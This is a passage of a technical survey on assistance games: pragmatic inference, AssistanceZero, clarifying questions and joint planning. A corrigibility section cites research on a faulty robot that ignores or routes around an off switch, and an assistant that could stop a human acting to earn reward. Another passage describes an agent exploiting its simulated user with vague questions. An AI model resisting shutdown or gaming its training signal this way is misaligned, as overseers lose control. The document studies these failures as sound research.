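At b = 0.1, R3's belief after "side" passes 1/2 only if β_H exceeds about 58 when β_R = 0.1, about 10 when β_R = 1 and about 370,000 when β_R = 10. Moderate noise in R1 (β_R = 1) therefore works far better than very little (β_R = 10). The result also depends on the order in which the players become perfectly rational. If R1 becomes exact first, H2 is indifferent and the recursion stalls. The theorem requires H2 to become exact while R1 is still slightly noisy, in which case she separates the goals.

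### The theorem

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call a game action-separable, at a given state and prior, if it meets two conditions in this limit. The first is that no action is optimal for H2 under two different goals, so each goal has a set of signalling actions to itself. They call the list of these sets the pedagogic leverage map. The second is that signalling costs nothing: after any action in a goal's set, some reply by the robot still gives the pair the full oracle value for that goal,

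max over a_R of Q_O(s, a_H, a_R; θ) = V_O(s; θ).

In an action-separable game, H2 and R3 are a joint optimum, and so also an equilibrium. Under any goal θ, the human following H2 chooses an action from that goal's set. She would never choose it under another goal, so the robot becomes certain of θ. Following R3, the robot then picks the best reply for θ, which by the second condition earns the oracle value. From the next step on, both players know the goal and can follow the oracle's plan. No pair of policies can earn more than the players could if the robot knew the goal from the start, so H2 and R3 achieve the highest possible value under every goal.

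The block game meets both conditions for every prior strictly between 0 and 1. "Side" then "side" earns 2 when she wants the low shape, and "top" then "side" earns 2 when she wants the tall one.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. One round reaches the joint optimum in the supplies game, which meets neither condition because three actions can't separate infinitely many values of θ and sending the middle signal loses some reward. The proof can't cover such a game because it establishes optimality by showing that the pair reaches the oracle value.

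### The algorithm and the codes it misses

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac turn the theorem into an algorithm, Pragmatic-Pedagogic Best Response. It takes the state, the prior and a finite β_R as inputs and computes H0's policy for a perfectly rational human. For each action the human could take, it computes R1's belief, R1's noisy reply and the resulting value to H2 under each goal. It then collects H2's best actions for every goal. If an action is best for two goals, or makes the oracle value for its own goal unattainable, the algorithm returns that the game is not separable. Otherwise it returns the map between goals and best actions. R3 uses this map to look up the goal that the human's action signals, then plays the oracle's reply.

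The running time is proportional to the number of goals times the number of human actions times the number of robot actions. With ten of each, that is on the order of 1,000 operations, whereas a one-step game of that size has 10²⁰ pairs of policies. The count excludes computing H0's values and the oracle values, which could take most of the time in a long task, although it is still ordinary planning with a known goal.

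A positive answer is reliable for any β_R, because the proof needs only a map that meets the two conditions, however it was found. A negative answer is less reliable. In one example, a human sends signal a, b or c, and the robot then fetches one of three objects. Fetching the right one is worth 1. Sending b for goal 1, or c for goal 1 or 2, subtracts 1 from the payoff, and no other use of a signal carries a penalty. Goals 1, 2 and 3 have prior probabilities 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. Sending a for goal 1, b for goal 2 and c for goal 3 avoids the penalty and could always earn 1.

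At β_R = 1 the algorithm doesn't find this code. A human with goal 2 slightly prefers signal a, because R1 fetches her object with probability 0.2625 after a and 0.2607 after b. Signal b rules out goal 1, but most of goal 1's probability moves to goal 3, which makes R1 more likely to fetch the third object. Goals 1 and 2 therefore share signal a, and H2 and R3 score 0.9 instead of 1. At β_R = 0.5 the preference reverses and the algorithm finds the perfect code, so the noise level can determine whether one round succeeds.

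An engineer can also search directly for a code that loses no value. For each goal, the engineer lists the human actions that keep the oracle value achievable, then matches every goal with an action that no other goal uses. Standard matching methods do this quickly. In the block game, the low shape allows only "side", which leaves "top" for the tall shape, so the code follows by elimination and needs no noise. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac suggest that there may be ways to find the solution other than computing the levels in turn.

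If a game has several such matchings, the players still have to settle on the same one. The recursion selects one by starting from H0. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac compare the result to a Schelling point, a solution that people converge on without talking because it stands out, as noon does for a meeting time. Their tests computed how R1's and R3's beliefs respond to simulated humans, so experiments with people would be needed to learn whether H2's code stands out to them in the block game.

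### Games outside the conditions

With two possible placements, one action can separate at most two goals. If the players could also build a third shape, at least two shapes would have to share a signal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this split leverage and leave it for future work. More steps would help, since n choices between two actions give 2ⁿ sequences, but ten goals would still need at least four steps. The assistant would have to plan for those steps. If it assumed that it would know the goal after the next step, it would be wrong, and it would assign no value to a move that keeps several goals open until the human finishes her signal.

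Signals that carry a penalty fail the second condition even if they are clear. The best code in the earlier game with a penalised button earns 0.95, below the oracle value of 1, so the algorithm would reject it although nothing better exists. Whether a signal is worth its penalty depends on how likely each goal is and how much the assistant's later actions matter. The theorem avoids this trade-off by requiring the penalty to be zero.

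The limiting formulas also don't define R3's response to an action outside every goal's set. This doesn't affect the proof, because H2 never takes such an action, but a person might. In the block game, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac exclude odd placements, such as a block far from the stack, because they are exponentially less likely under either goal. They expect that a robot that saw one would typically lose confidence and not act, but the algorithm doesn't include this behaviour.

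### Whether the assistant is corrigible

Lazarski (2026) calls the assistant "corrigible by design" in *One Step to Alignment*, a Princeton senior thesis with an earlier version of the result. In the later paper, "corrigible" means that the human can convey and achieve any goal, whatever the robot initially believes. R3 meets this definition in the block game, but R1 does not for priors below 1/3. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac also cite this control in reply to the objection that pragmatic assistants rely too heavily on people teaching on purpose.

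R3's pass is less impressive than it sounds, because R3 places its block at the side after either of her actions. That placement is right for the low shape if she used the side and right for the tall shape if she used the top. Her action changes R3's belief but not its placement, so a robot programmed to use the side every time, with no model of her, would give her the same control. R1 does change its placement in response to hers, but she loses control because the change cancels her choice. The example proves that literal inference can take control away from a user. A game in which the robot has to fetch different objects would be a better test of whether pragmatic inference gives it back.

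The claim "whatever the robot initially believes" also depends on H2 being perfectly rational. If β_H is finite, R3 has its own threshold. The table uses β_R = 1 and, as in the paper, sets R1's belief at the ceiling.

| Prior for the low shape | R1's ceiling | H2's gain from "top" when she wants the tall shape | β_H above which R3 builds the low shape after "side" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.68 | about 1 |
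| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.20 | about 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.017 | about 270 |
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.0017 | about 4,100 |

At a prior of 0.01, R3 has to assume that the human almost always acts on a difference of 0.017, which is less than 1% of the reward for a finished shape. An engineer can build in this assumption, and the algorithm does so by taking the limit. The human can then steer the robot from any positive prior, but only because the robot treats every placement as a deliberate, error-free signal.

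"Corrigible" usually means something broader elsewhere in AI safety. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes a 2015 definition by Soares and colleagues, under which a corrigible system cooperates with "what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", despite default incentives to resist shutdown or changes to its preferences. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) lists further requirements from the same work, such as not deceiving the programmers and tending to repair broken safety measures. The theorem doesn't address these requirements, because the block game has no off switch and nobody can alter the robot.

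It also assumes that the robot's list of goals is complete. Suppose the human wants a tower of four blocks, which needs both remaining blocks on top. R3 gives this goal a prior of zero, so it places its block at the side whatever she does. She is as helpless as she was with R1. Assuming a more rational human makes no difference.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how much harm such errors can do. A robot that learns from human instructions chooses between a risky action worth 2 − 52θ and a safe one worth 1, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In 10% of cases, a programming error turns the minus sign into a plus. The faulty robot then values the risky action at 2 or 54, both more than 1, so nothing it could learn about θ would change its choice. When θ is 1, the true result is −50. This happens in 5% of all cases and lowers the expected value by 2.5, which is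 more than the robot can gain in any other case. An off switch doesn't help if the robot decides for itself whether to obey, because it still miscalculates that carrying on has the higher value.

*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* identifies another weakness of one-step models. A robot that expects to act again would lose everything it could learn and do later if it shut down. Games that end after one round, including the block game, leave out this loss.

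Other designs separate obedience from inference. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) adds terms to the robot's objective for deferring to the human and preserving her access to the off switch, separate from the task reward. Carey considers a simpler version in which the robot must shut down when told to, which raises the best expected reward in his example from below zero to 0.9. But if the faulty robot can reach its goal by a route where the switch doesn't work, it takes that route.

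## Computing one player's best response over many steps

In the block game, each player had one placement left, so each level took only a few lines of arithmetic. In a longer task, computing each best response is a planning problem. The assistant has to plan without knowing the goal, and the human has to account for how the assistant's belief will change. Exact solutions are practical only in small games, and researchers have approximated the human's and the assistant's best responses in very different ways.

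### The assistant's side

When the human's policy is fixed, the assistant faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem in which a single decision-maker can't see part of the state and has to infer it from observations. Here the goal is the hidden part, and the human's actions are the observations.

If the players act at the same time and the human is H0, the value of the assistant's best plan from state s with belief b is

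V(s, b) = max over a_R of E[ r(s, a_H, a_R; θ) + γ V(s′, b′) ].

The expectation averages over the goals in b, the human's actions under each goal and the possible next states. Here b′ is the belief after her action. An assistant's action can therefore be valuable because it earns reward now or because it helps the assistant learn the human's goal. For example, a robot tidying a desk might file one sheet of paper first to see whether the owner takes it back. QMDP, the shortcut used in the block game, leaves out the value of learning from such actions.

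The problem takes a lot of computation because there are so many possible beliefs. If the human has five actions to choose from at each step, there are 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, possible action sequences over 20 steps, and each can leave the assistant with a different belief.

Higher levels require even more computation. H2's choices depend on what R1 would believe, so R3 has to track R1's belief to predict H2 and its own belief to decide what to do. R5 has to track three beliefs. This extra work was not apparent in the one-step games because all the assistants start from the same prior.

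### The human's side

When the assistant's policy is fixed, the human has nothing to infer. She knows her goal and sees the state. She can also compute the assistant's belief, as Lazarski and Fernández Fisac point out, because both players know the prior and see the same actions. She therefore faces an ordinary planning problem whose state combines the world, her goal and the assistant's belief, although Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe it as a POMDP with that same state. Since her goal never changes, she can solve the problem for that goal alone.

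To plan exactly, the human needs a value for every belief about her goal that her actions might lead the assistant to hold. Each belief is a list of probabilities, one for each possible goal. If these probabilities vary in steps of one hundredth, there are 101 possible beliefs over two goals, 5,151 over three and about 4.3 trillion over ten.

### Demonstrations computed to teach

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid planning over beliefs in apprenticeship games such as the supplies game. They assume that the reward is linear in a set of features φ, so the reward in state s is θ·φ(s). In a navigation task, each feature could measure how close the robot is to some landmark, and θ would represent how much the human likes or dislikes the robot being near each landmark. Adding up the features along a path τ gives its feature counts φ(τ), and the path's total reward is θ·φ(τ).

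Two policies with the same expected feature counts earn the same reward. A robot that takes the demonstration for expert behaviour can therefore look for a policy that reproduces the counts it observed. Knowing this, the human first works out φ_θ, the counts that the robot would expect on average from someone with her goal. She then demonstrates the path

τ = argmax [ θ·φ(τ) − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖² ].

The first term is the reward she earns during the demonstration, and the second is a penalty for differing from what the robot expects. At η = 0 she is the expert demonstrator, and as η grows she gives up more reward to be understood. The squared distance is a proxy for the robot's regret, the reward it loses by acting on its estimate of θ instead of the true value. The human cares about regret, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that it took too much computation to use here.

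Suppose a demonstration lasts ten steps, and the human can spend each step at any of three places. A step is worth 1 at A, 0.8 at B and 0 at C. An expert spends all ten steps at A. A robot that models the human as Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 expects 4.6 steps at A, 3.7 at B and 1.7 at C. With η = 0.1, the formula selects six steps at A and four at B. She earns 9.2 instead of 10, but the robot can rank all three places. It can't tell from the expert's demonstration whether B is better than C, which matters if it later starts in a place where it can't get to A.

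The researchers tested the method on a grid. Starting from the middle of the map, a simulated human steered the robot for the first half of the time steps. The robot then acted on its own from a random starting position. The reward depended on 3 or 10 features, with weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The researchers compared the two kinds of demonstration on 500 random reward functions. The robot learned by maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that a person chooses a whole path with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward.

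The experiment used three measures of error:

- the robot's regret;
- the distance between the true and the inferred rewards;
- the divergence between the paths that the two reward functions predict.

The teaching demonstrations did better on all three measures (F > 962 and p < 0.0001 for each). The measures were only weakly related to each other, which makes their agreement more informative. On the two measures other than regret, the advantage was larger with 3 features than with 10, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues interpret as a sign that fewer features are easier to teach.

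These statistics show that the difference is very consistent, but not how large it is. The simulated human also had advantages that a real one would lack. She knew the robot's learning algorithm, and the researchers had tuned η for her in advance.

### Why moderate noise helps the learner

In a follow-up experiment, the researchers varied λ, their name for β, which sets how rational the robot expects the human to be. The human adapted her demonstrations to each value. Regret was lowest at intermediate values. To explain why, the table gives the average number of steps the robot expects her to spend at each of the three places, A, B and C.

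| β assumed by the robot | If B is worth 0.8 | If B is worth 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3, 3.3, 3.3 | 3.3, 3.3, 3.3 |
| 1 | 4.6, 3.7, 1.7 | 5.5, 2.5, 2.0 |
| 100 | 10, 0, 0 | 10, 0, 0 |

At β = 0, the robot expects random behaviour whatever she wants, so it learns nothing from her actions. At β = 100, it expects her to stay at A as long as A is the best place, so the value of B doesn't affect its prediction. The robot predicts different behaviour for the two goals only at intermediate values of β, where she can choose a path that resembles one prediction more than the other. The inference ceiling in the block game has a similar cause.

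So the best β for a learner with a deliberate teacher may differ from the β that best describes how people act. The experiment held the robot's inference method fixed and computed only the human's response to it, so it stops at H2.

### AssistanceZero

*AssistanceZero*, by Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, approximates the assistant's best response in a much larger game, the Minecraft Building Assistance Game. A human and an assistant build a house in a world of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, and only the human can see the plan. Placing or breaking a block earns 1 if it brings the building closer to the plan and −1 if it takes it further away. The game has more than 20,000 possible actions and about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, whereas earlier studies of assistance games had fewer than 20 goals.

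The researchers first tried PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts a policy directly from rewards. The resulting assistant did not help. The shared reward is noisy because it also depends on the human's actions, and most of the blocks the assistant places early in training are wrong. It therefore learns to build almost nothing. The best PPO variant helped slightly, but it was rewarded only for its own actions. The researchers warn that this change could be dangerous, since such an assistant may earn more reward by preventing the human from acting so that it can do the work itself.

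AssistanceZero, their own algorithm, separates predicting the plan from deciding what to do. A neural network with a memory of past states and actions produces four outputs:

- a probability for each action the assistant could take;
- an estimate of the future reward;
- a forecast of the plan, giving the probability of each block type at each location;
- a forecast of the human's next action.

The assistant uses these outputs in a tree search adapted from AlphaZero, the program that learned to play Go and chess. The search tries an assistant action, draws a human action from the forecast, computes the new state and scores the step by its average reward over the forecast plans. It repeats this until it reaches a situation it has not examined before. It then adds the network's estimate of future reward and passes the total back to the actions that led there.

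During training, the assistant runs 100 of these simulations before each action. The network then learns to reproduce the search's choices and to predict the actual rewards, human actions and plans. A full training run covers 500 rounds of 64 steps in each of 256 parallel games, or about 8.2 million steps.

The forecast of the plan replaces an exact belief. A belief over every possible house would need about 10⁴⁰⁰ probabilities, while the forecast needs ten for each of 1,100 locations. The forecast treats locations separately, so it can't express that two walls are either both stone or both wood. This doesn't affect the expected reward of placing one block, which depends only on the probabilities at that location, much as only the mean mattered in the supplies game. But links between locations affect what the assistant will learn from later actions. The search can account for these links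 because the network makes a new forecast after each simulated step.

The researchers tested the assistants on houses not used in training. In place of a human, they used a model that imitates recorded players.

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks the human placed or broke | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best PPO variant | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
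| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The trained network did just as well when it chose actions without search, building 27.3% of the house, so its advantage over PPO doesn't come from extra computation at the time of use. Memory was essential, as one would expect in a POMDP. In a separate comparison, the full network built 25.2% of the house, while a version without the recurrent layers that carry information from step to step built −0.6%, meaning that its mistakes slightly outweighed its help.

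### Which human to respond to

An exact best response to a poor model of people can still be a poor assistant, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models. They recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions. In half of the sessions the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced player acted as assistant. The next table compares four of the models. Cross-entropy measures how badly a model predicts the actions of people building alone, so lower is better.

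| Human model | Cross-entropy | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, maximising reward | 12.23 | 99% |
| AlphaZero, maximising reward | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation of all recordings | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation combined with search (piKL) | 1.98 | 75% |
| People | – | 80% |

The reward-maximising models build faster than people do and predict their actions badly. The imitator predicts individual actions best but builds more slowly than people, apparently because its small errors accumulate. The combined method, piKL, searches for actions that earn a high reward but favours those to which the imitator assigns high probability. It predicts people's actions nearly as well as the imitator and builds at close to human speed.

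The researchers also trained an assistant with each model and then paired it with all the other models. The assistants trained with reward-maximising humans did worst. This is evidence against starting the recursion from a perfectly rational H0 in such a complex task, even though that H0 worked well in the small games.

Building alone, the piKL model that learned from all the recordings took 245 block actions and completed 90.0% of the house. With AssistanceZero's help, it took 179 actions and the pair completed 92.6%. AssistanceZero built 26.0% of the house, and Laidlaw and colleagues compared this with two assistants based on imitation. One predicts the human's next action and carries it out when confident, like autocomplete for programmers, and it built 2.3%. The other started from the same predictions and then learned from recordings of the expert human assistant, and it built 2.9%.

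The researchers did not compare AssistanceZero with full reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns from people's ratings of its actions. They argue that people would find it hard to rate single moves, such as a step to the left.

In a study that followed, sixteen people each practised on one house and then built it four more times: alone, with the assistant that imitates the expert, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human. The order varied to balance out the effect of practice, and participants did not know which assistant they had. They rated helpfulness on a five-point scale, giving the imitator 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human expert 4.0. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05, one-sided). The study is small, but it is rare evidence that an assistant computed against a model of the human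 can help real people with a task this complex.

### Its place among the levels

The assistant is an approximate best response to a fixed human model, so its level depends on that model. The search inside piKL assumes the other player does nothing, which makes the human model close to H0 and the assistant close to R1.

The model doesn't match H0 perfectly. It reacts to blocks the assistant has already placed, because they are part of the state. It also imitates recorded sessions, half of which involved a human assistant, so it may have picked up some habits of working with a partner, perhaps including ways of showing the goal.

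Laidlaw and colleagues report that the assistant understands pragmatic communication and learns from corrections. In one example, it builds the walls too tall, the human breaks one block, and it removes the other extra blocks. A literal assistant can do this too, so the example doesn't show that the assistant is an R3. Breaking a misplaced block earns H0 a reward, so she would do it without any intention to teach, and her action still reveals how tall the wall should be.

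To continue the recursion, an engineer could have piKL's search predict the trained assistant's actions instead of treating it as idle. This would give something like H2, and a new training run against that model would give something like R3. H2 may predict people poorly, because the human models that optimised hardest in the comparison predicted people worst, and H2 has more to optimise than H0. The engineer couldn't use the original recordings to correct H2, since nobody in them works with this assistant. Sessions from the human study could provide some of the missing data.

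### Responding to users who talk

In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to assistants built on large language models. They define a conversational assistance game in which the user's intent is hidden and messages count as actions. They fix a policy for the user, which turns the game into a POMDP as before. They consider exact planning intractable and argue that earlier solvers, including AssistanceZero, can't handle goals and conversations in natural language.

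The fixed user here starts with a request and answers questions according to her intent. H0 has no exact counterpart, because this user addresses the assistant from the start. Ordinary language serves as the initial code for conveying intent, as task actions did in the building game.

REVOIR uses a language model to write a few hypotheses about the user's intent and score how well each fits the conversation. It then simulates the user's answer to a possible question, updates the hypotheses and estimates how well the assistant could act afterwards. It asks only if the gain outweighs the drawbacks of asking.

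Instead of waiting, the earlier assistant that is 70% sure which object to fetch could ask a question that settles the matter and reduces the reward by the same 0.1. Asking is worth 0.9 and fetching at once 0.7, so it should ask. But if the user can correct a wrong choice with the same 0.1 reduction, fetching first is worth 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.97, and the question is no longer worthwhile. Unlike QMDP, REVOIR counts only what a simulated reply would contribute.

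On a simulated household task with hidden preferences, such as wanting non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it can undervalue a question whose answer is useful only when combined with the answer to the next question. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found it reasonably robust to errors in its model of the user, but they have not evaluated it with real users.

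Training against a simulated user is also risky because a best response exploits the simulator's flaws. In preliminary experiments for *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), the simulated user revealed the next part of her goal even when the agent's question was vague. The agent soon did little except repeat vague questions, which failed in more complex tasks. The researchers then trained the agent with a stricter simulated user.

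Changing the simulated user generally requires retraining. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) describes two training runs, with roughly 150,000 episodes, that differ only in whether the simulated user is patient or impatient.

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of simulator matters to people. They used reinforcement learning to train copies of the same small language model with different simulated users. One simulator was a language model prompted to play a user, and another was trained on real users' messages. The assistant had no access to the user's intent, but the language models that scored the conversation did, so the set-up closely resembles an assistance game with a fixed human.

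In a study with 283 participants, the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained model. This was no measurable gain, although the assistant's reward with its own training partner had risen. The assistant trained with the simulator based on real messages won 58.1%. Suh and colleagues also tested larger simulators, scoring the resulting assistants on a benchmark of real requests. Enlarging the role-playing simulator brought no clear improvement, but enlarging the one based on real messages from 7 to 32 billion parameters raised the assistant's win rate over the untrained model from 67.9% to 75.0%.

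## Solving for both players in a single backward pass

The methods described so far hold one player's policy fixed while they compute the other's. A planner can instead work backwards from the last step and choose for both players at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed in 2016 that ordinary one-player planning methods can do this for assistance games, and in 2018 Malik and colleagues exponentially reduced the computation required. The result is the jointly optimal pair of policies, which iterated best response approximates but does not always reach. The exact calculation is practical only in small games, and the pair is optimal only if the human follows her policy.

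### One planner for two players

Suppose a coordinator sees everything both players see but doesn't know the human's goal. Her right action depends on that goal, so the coordinator can give her a rule, such as "wait if you want a sandwich, and prepare tomatoes if you want soup". She then takes the action the rule gives for her goal. The assistant has no private information, so the coordinator gives it a single action.

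Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis developed this construction in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (2012) for teams whose members share some of their information. They prove that every set of policies for the team corresponds to a coordinator strategy with the same expected cost, and vice versa. The best coordinator strategy therefore gives the team's joint optimum. Nobody has to play the coordinator during the task, because the coordinator uses only information that all the members have and each member can repeat its calculation separately.

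One of their examples has two controllers. Both see a shared signal, and each also sees a private one. All signals and actions have two possible values. A controller's policy assigns an action to each of the four signal combinations, so each controller has 2⁴ = 16 policies, and together they have 16 × 16 = 256 pairs of policies. The coordinator sees the shared signal first, so for each value of that signal it only needs to give each controller a rule from private signal to action. Each controller has four possible rules, which makes 4 × 4 = 16 pairs for each value of the shared signal, so the coordinator compares 16 + 16 = 32 options instead of 256.

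The coordinator doesn't know the goal, so it faces a POMDP. It can update its belief easily because it chose the human's rule. After the human acts, every goal that the rule maps to a different action drops to probability zero, and the remaining goals keep their relative odds. The coordinator has to track only one belief, whereas R5 in the recursion has to track three.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues applied the construction to assistance games, where it works unusually well. In a general team, each member keeps making private observations, and the coordinator has to consider every history the members might have seen. Finding the joint optimum is NEXP-complete, and general exact methods take doubly exponential time. *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing* (2023) relies on a 1985 proof by Tsitsiklis and Athans that even a one-step decision problem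 for a team is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case quickly. In an assistance game, however, the only private information is the goal, which the human learns once at the start. The coordinator's hidden state is just the state of the world and the goal, with |S| × |Θ| possible values however long the game lasts.

### Counting the coordinator's choices

At each step, the coordinator chooses one of |A_H|^|Θ| rules for the human and one of |A_R| actions for the assistant. In the kitchen game of Malik and colleagues, each player can prepare bread, meat, tomatoes or nothing. With two recipes, there are 4² = 16 rules and four assistant actions, or 64 choices. With six recipes there are 16,384 choices, and with ten there are about 4.2 million, although each player still has only four actions.

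The number of plans grows faster still, because a plan has to include a response to everything the human might do. In the worst case for a POMDP, adding a step raises the number of plans from N to |A| × N^|Z|, where |A| is the number of actions and |Z| the number of possible observations (*Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs*, 2011). In a smaller kitchen with two ingredients and two recipes, each player has three options, so the coordinator has 3² × 3 = 27 choices per step and observes one of three human actions. That makes 27 × 27³ = 531,441 two-step plans before the planner discards any.

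### The modified Bellman update

Each step of the backward calculation is a Bellman update, which computes the value of a plan from the values of the shorter plans that follow. Malik and colleagues changed this update so that the coordinator no longer has to try every rule for the human. Once the assistant's plan is fixed, the human knows her goal and how the assistant will respond to each of her actions. The coordinator can therefore find her best action for each goal by comparing her actions directly.

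Write an assistant plan as σ = (a_R, v), where a_R is its action now and v(a_H) is the plan it follows if the human takes action a_H. Let α_σ(s, θ) be the expected reward from state s if her goal is θ and the assistant follows σ. The calculation starts at the last step and repeats the following:

1. List the candidate plans by combining each assistant action with each way of assigning a shorter plan to each human action.
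2. For each candidate, state and goal, compute what every human action would lead to.
3. Keep the highest of these values as the value of the candidate for that state and goal.
4. Discard candidates that are not the best choice under any belief, then move back one step.

Steps 2 and 3 amount to the equation

α_σ(s, θ) = r(s; θ) + γ max over a_H of E[ α_v(a_H)(s′, θ) ].

At the first step, the planner averages each remaining plan's values over the prior and chooses the plan with the highest average.

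The sandwich and soup game shows how this works. The sandwich needs two bread and one meat, and the soup needs one bread, one meat and two tomatoes. Suppose there are two steps, any extra ingredient spoils the meal, and discounting is negligible. The assistant starts with meat and then responds as in the table. The last two columns give the reward if the human also chooses her second action well.

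| Human's first action | Assistant's second action | She wants a sandwich | She wants soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Bread | 1 | 0 |
| Bread | Tomatoes | 0 | 1 |
| Tomatoes | Bread | 0 | 1 |
| Meat | Nothing | 0 | 0 |

The highest value in each column is 1, so this plan earns 1 under either goal. The same comparison gives the human's rule, which is to wait if she wants a sandwich and to prepare bread or tomatoes if she wants soup. A plan in which the assistant always follows meat with tomatoes earns 0 if she wants a sandwich and 1 if she wants soup. It never does better than the first plan, so the planner can discard it.

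The planner saves computation by treating each goal separately. With four actions and six recipes, it compares 4 × 6 = 24 values for each state instead of 4⁶ = 4,096 rules. Malik and colleagues prove that their update still finds an optimal policy and reduces the time and memory for one backward step by a factor of |A_H|^|Θ|.

### Why the traps of alternation disappear

The update scores each assistant policy after the human has responded to it, as the algorithms of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues do in one-step games. This can't miss the joint optimum, because

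max over (π_H, π_R) of J = max over π_R of [ max over π_H of J ].

Iterated best response instead keeps the human's old policy while it scores a new assistant, so it can reject a better one.

The block game is small enough to calculate in full. The assistant chooses one reply to each of the human's two possible placements, which gives it four policies. The table shows each policy's reward for each shape when the human responds as well as possible, and its average reward when the low shape has a prior probability of 0.3.

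| Reply to "side" | Reply to "top" | Low shape | Tall shape | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side | Side | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Top | Side | 0 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Side | Top | 2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Top | Top | 0 | 2 | 1.4 |

The first policy is clearly the best, but exact alternation from H0 stalls at the second. If the human keeps behaving as H0, the first policy earns only 1.3, because she still puts her block at the side half the time when she wants the tall shape. The second earns 1.4, so the assistant has no reason to switch. The backward pass avoids this problem because it never assumes that she will keep behaving as before. Bad equilibria still exist in the game, but the planner compares their assistant policies with all the others and finds a better one.

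Nayyar and colleagues point out that some facts about a team's optimum can't be found by studying one player at a time. In a joint optimum, each player needs only the shared belief and their own private information. But if one player's fixed policy uses the whole history, the other may need the whole history to predict it.

### How much faster it was in 2018

Malik and colleagues timed exact planning with the standard update and with theirs on the kitchen game with two ingredients.

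| Recipes | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 s | 0.07 s |
| 3 | 395 s | 0.11 s |
| 4 | out of memory | 0.16 s |
| 5 | out of memory | 0.22 s |
| 6 | out of memory | 0.31 s |

These times are from 2018, on a computer with 16 GB of memory, but the pattern comes from the number of plans, not the hardware. For a two-step task, adding a third recipe multiplies the number of plans under the standard update by 81, close to the 89-fold increase in time. A fourth recipe would bring the total to about 3.5 billion plans. Under the modified update, there are 3 × 3³ = 81 two-step plans for any number of recipes, and additional recipes only add values to compute for each plan.

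Adding ingredients makes the problem harder to solve because the assistant has more actions to choose from and more human actions to respond to. With three ingredients, the standard method had not finished after two hours, while the modified method took five seconds.

The researchers also built their update into two approximate planners. Point-based value iteration computes plans only for a sample of beliefs. Given an hour on a game with five ingredients, the standard version found a plan worth 0, while the modified version reached the maximum of 0.9025. The modified version reached the same maximum with six and seven ingredients. POMCP estimates values by simulating many possible games, and the modified version keeps a running estimate of what each human action is worth under each goal. With four ingredients and four recipes, it reached an average value of 0.63 after 30,000 simulations,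 against 0.43 for the standard version. Results varied a lot between runs, with margins of about 0.2 on both averages.

Malik and colleagues prove a loose bound on the error of their point-based planner. The error is at most ε × (R_max − R_min)/(1 − γ)², where ε is the largest distance from any reachable belief to the nearest sampled belief. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.95, the bound is 400ε, so guaranteeing an error below 0.1 would require a sampled belief within 0.00025 of every reachable one. The evidence that the planner works well in the kitchen therefore comes more from the experiments than from this guarantee.

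### Waiting for a sandwich

In Malik and colleagues' solution to the sandwich and soup game, the assistant begins with meat. The human prepares tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Someone cooking alone would never wait, because waiting only delays the meal. But the assistant knows that she would have prepared tomatoes for soup, so it can infer from her waiting that she wants a sandwich.

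A literal human's first action reveals less about which recipe she wants. In the comparison, she picks at random from all three ingredients if she wants soup, and from bread and meat if she wants a sandwich. If both recipes are equally likely and she prepares bread, the probability of a sandwich rises only to (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/3) = 0.6. In games with three ingredients and various numbers of recipes, the joint optimum always produced the right meal, while the pair with the literal human failed up to half the time.

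Waiting doesn't reduce the reward, because two players can prepare four units in two steps and a sandwich needs only three. But the two-recipe game doesn't need a signal. Both meals contain at least one unit of meat and one of bread, so the assistant could prepare meat and then bread, whatever the human did. The human would add two units of tomatoes for soup, or one of bread for a sandwich. These two policies also earn the maximum reward. The example shows that signalling can be part of a joint optimum, but the games with more recipes are better evidence that it's useful.

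### When the human makes mistakes

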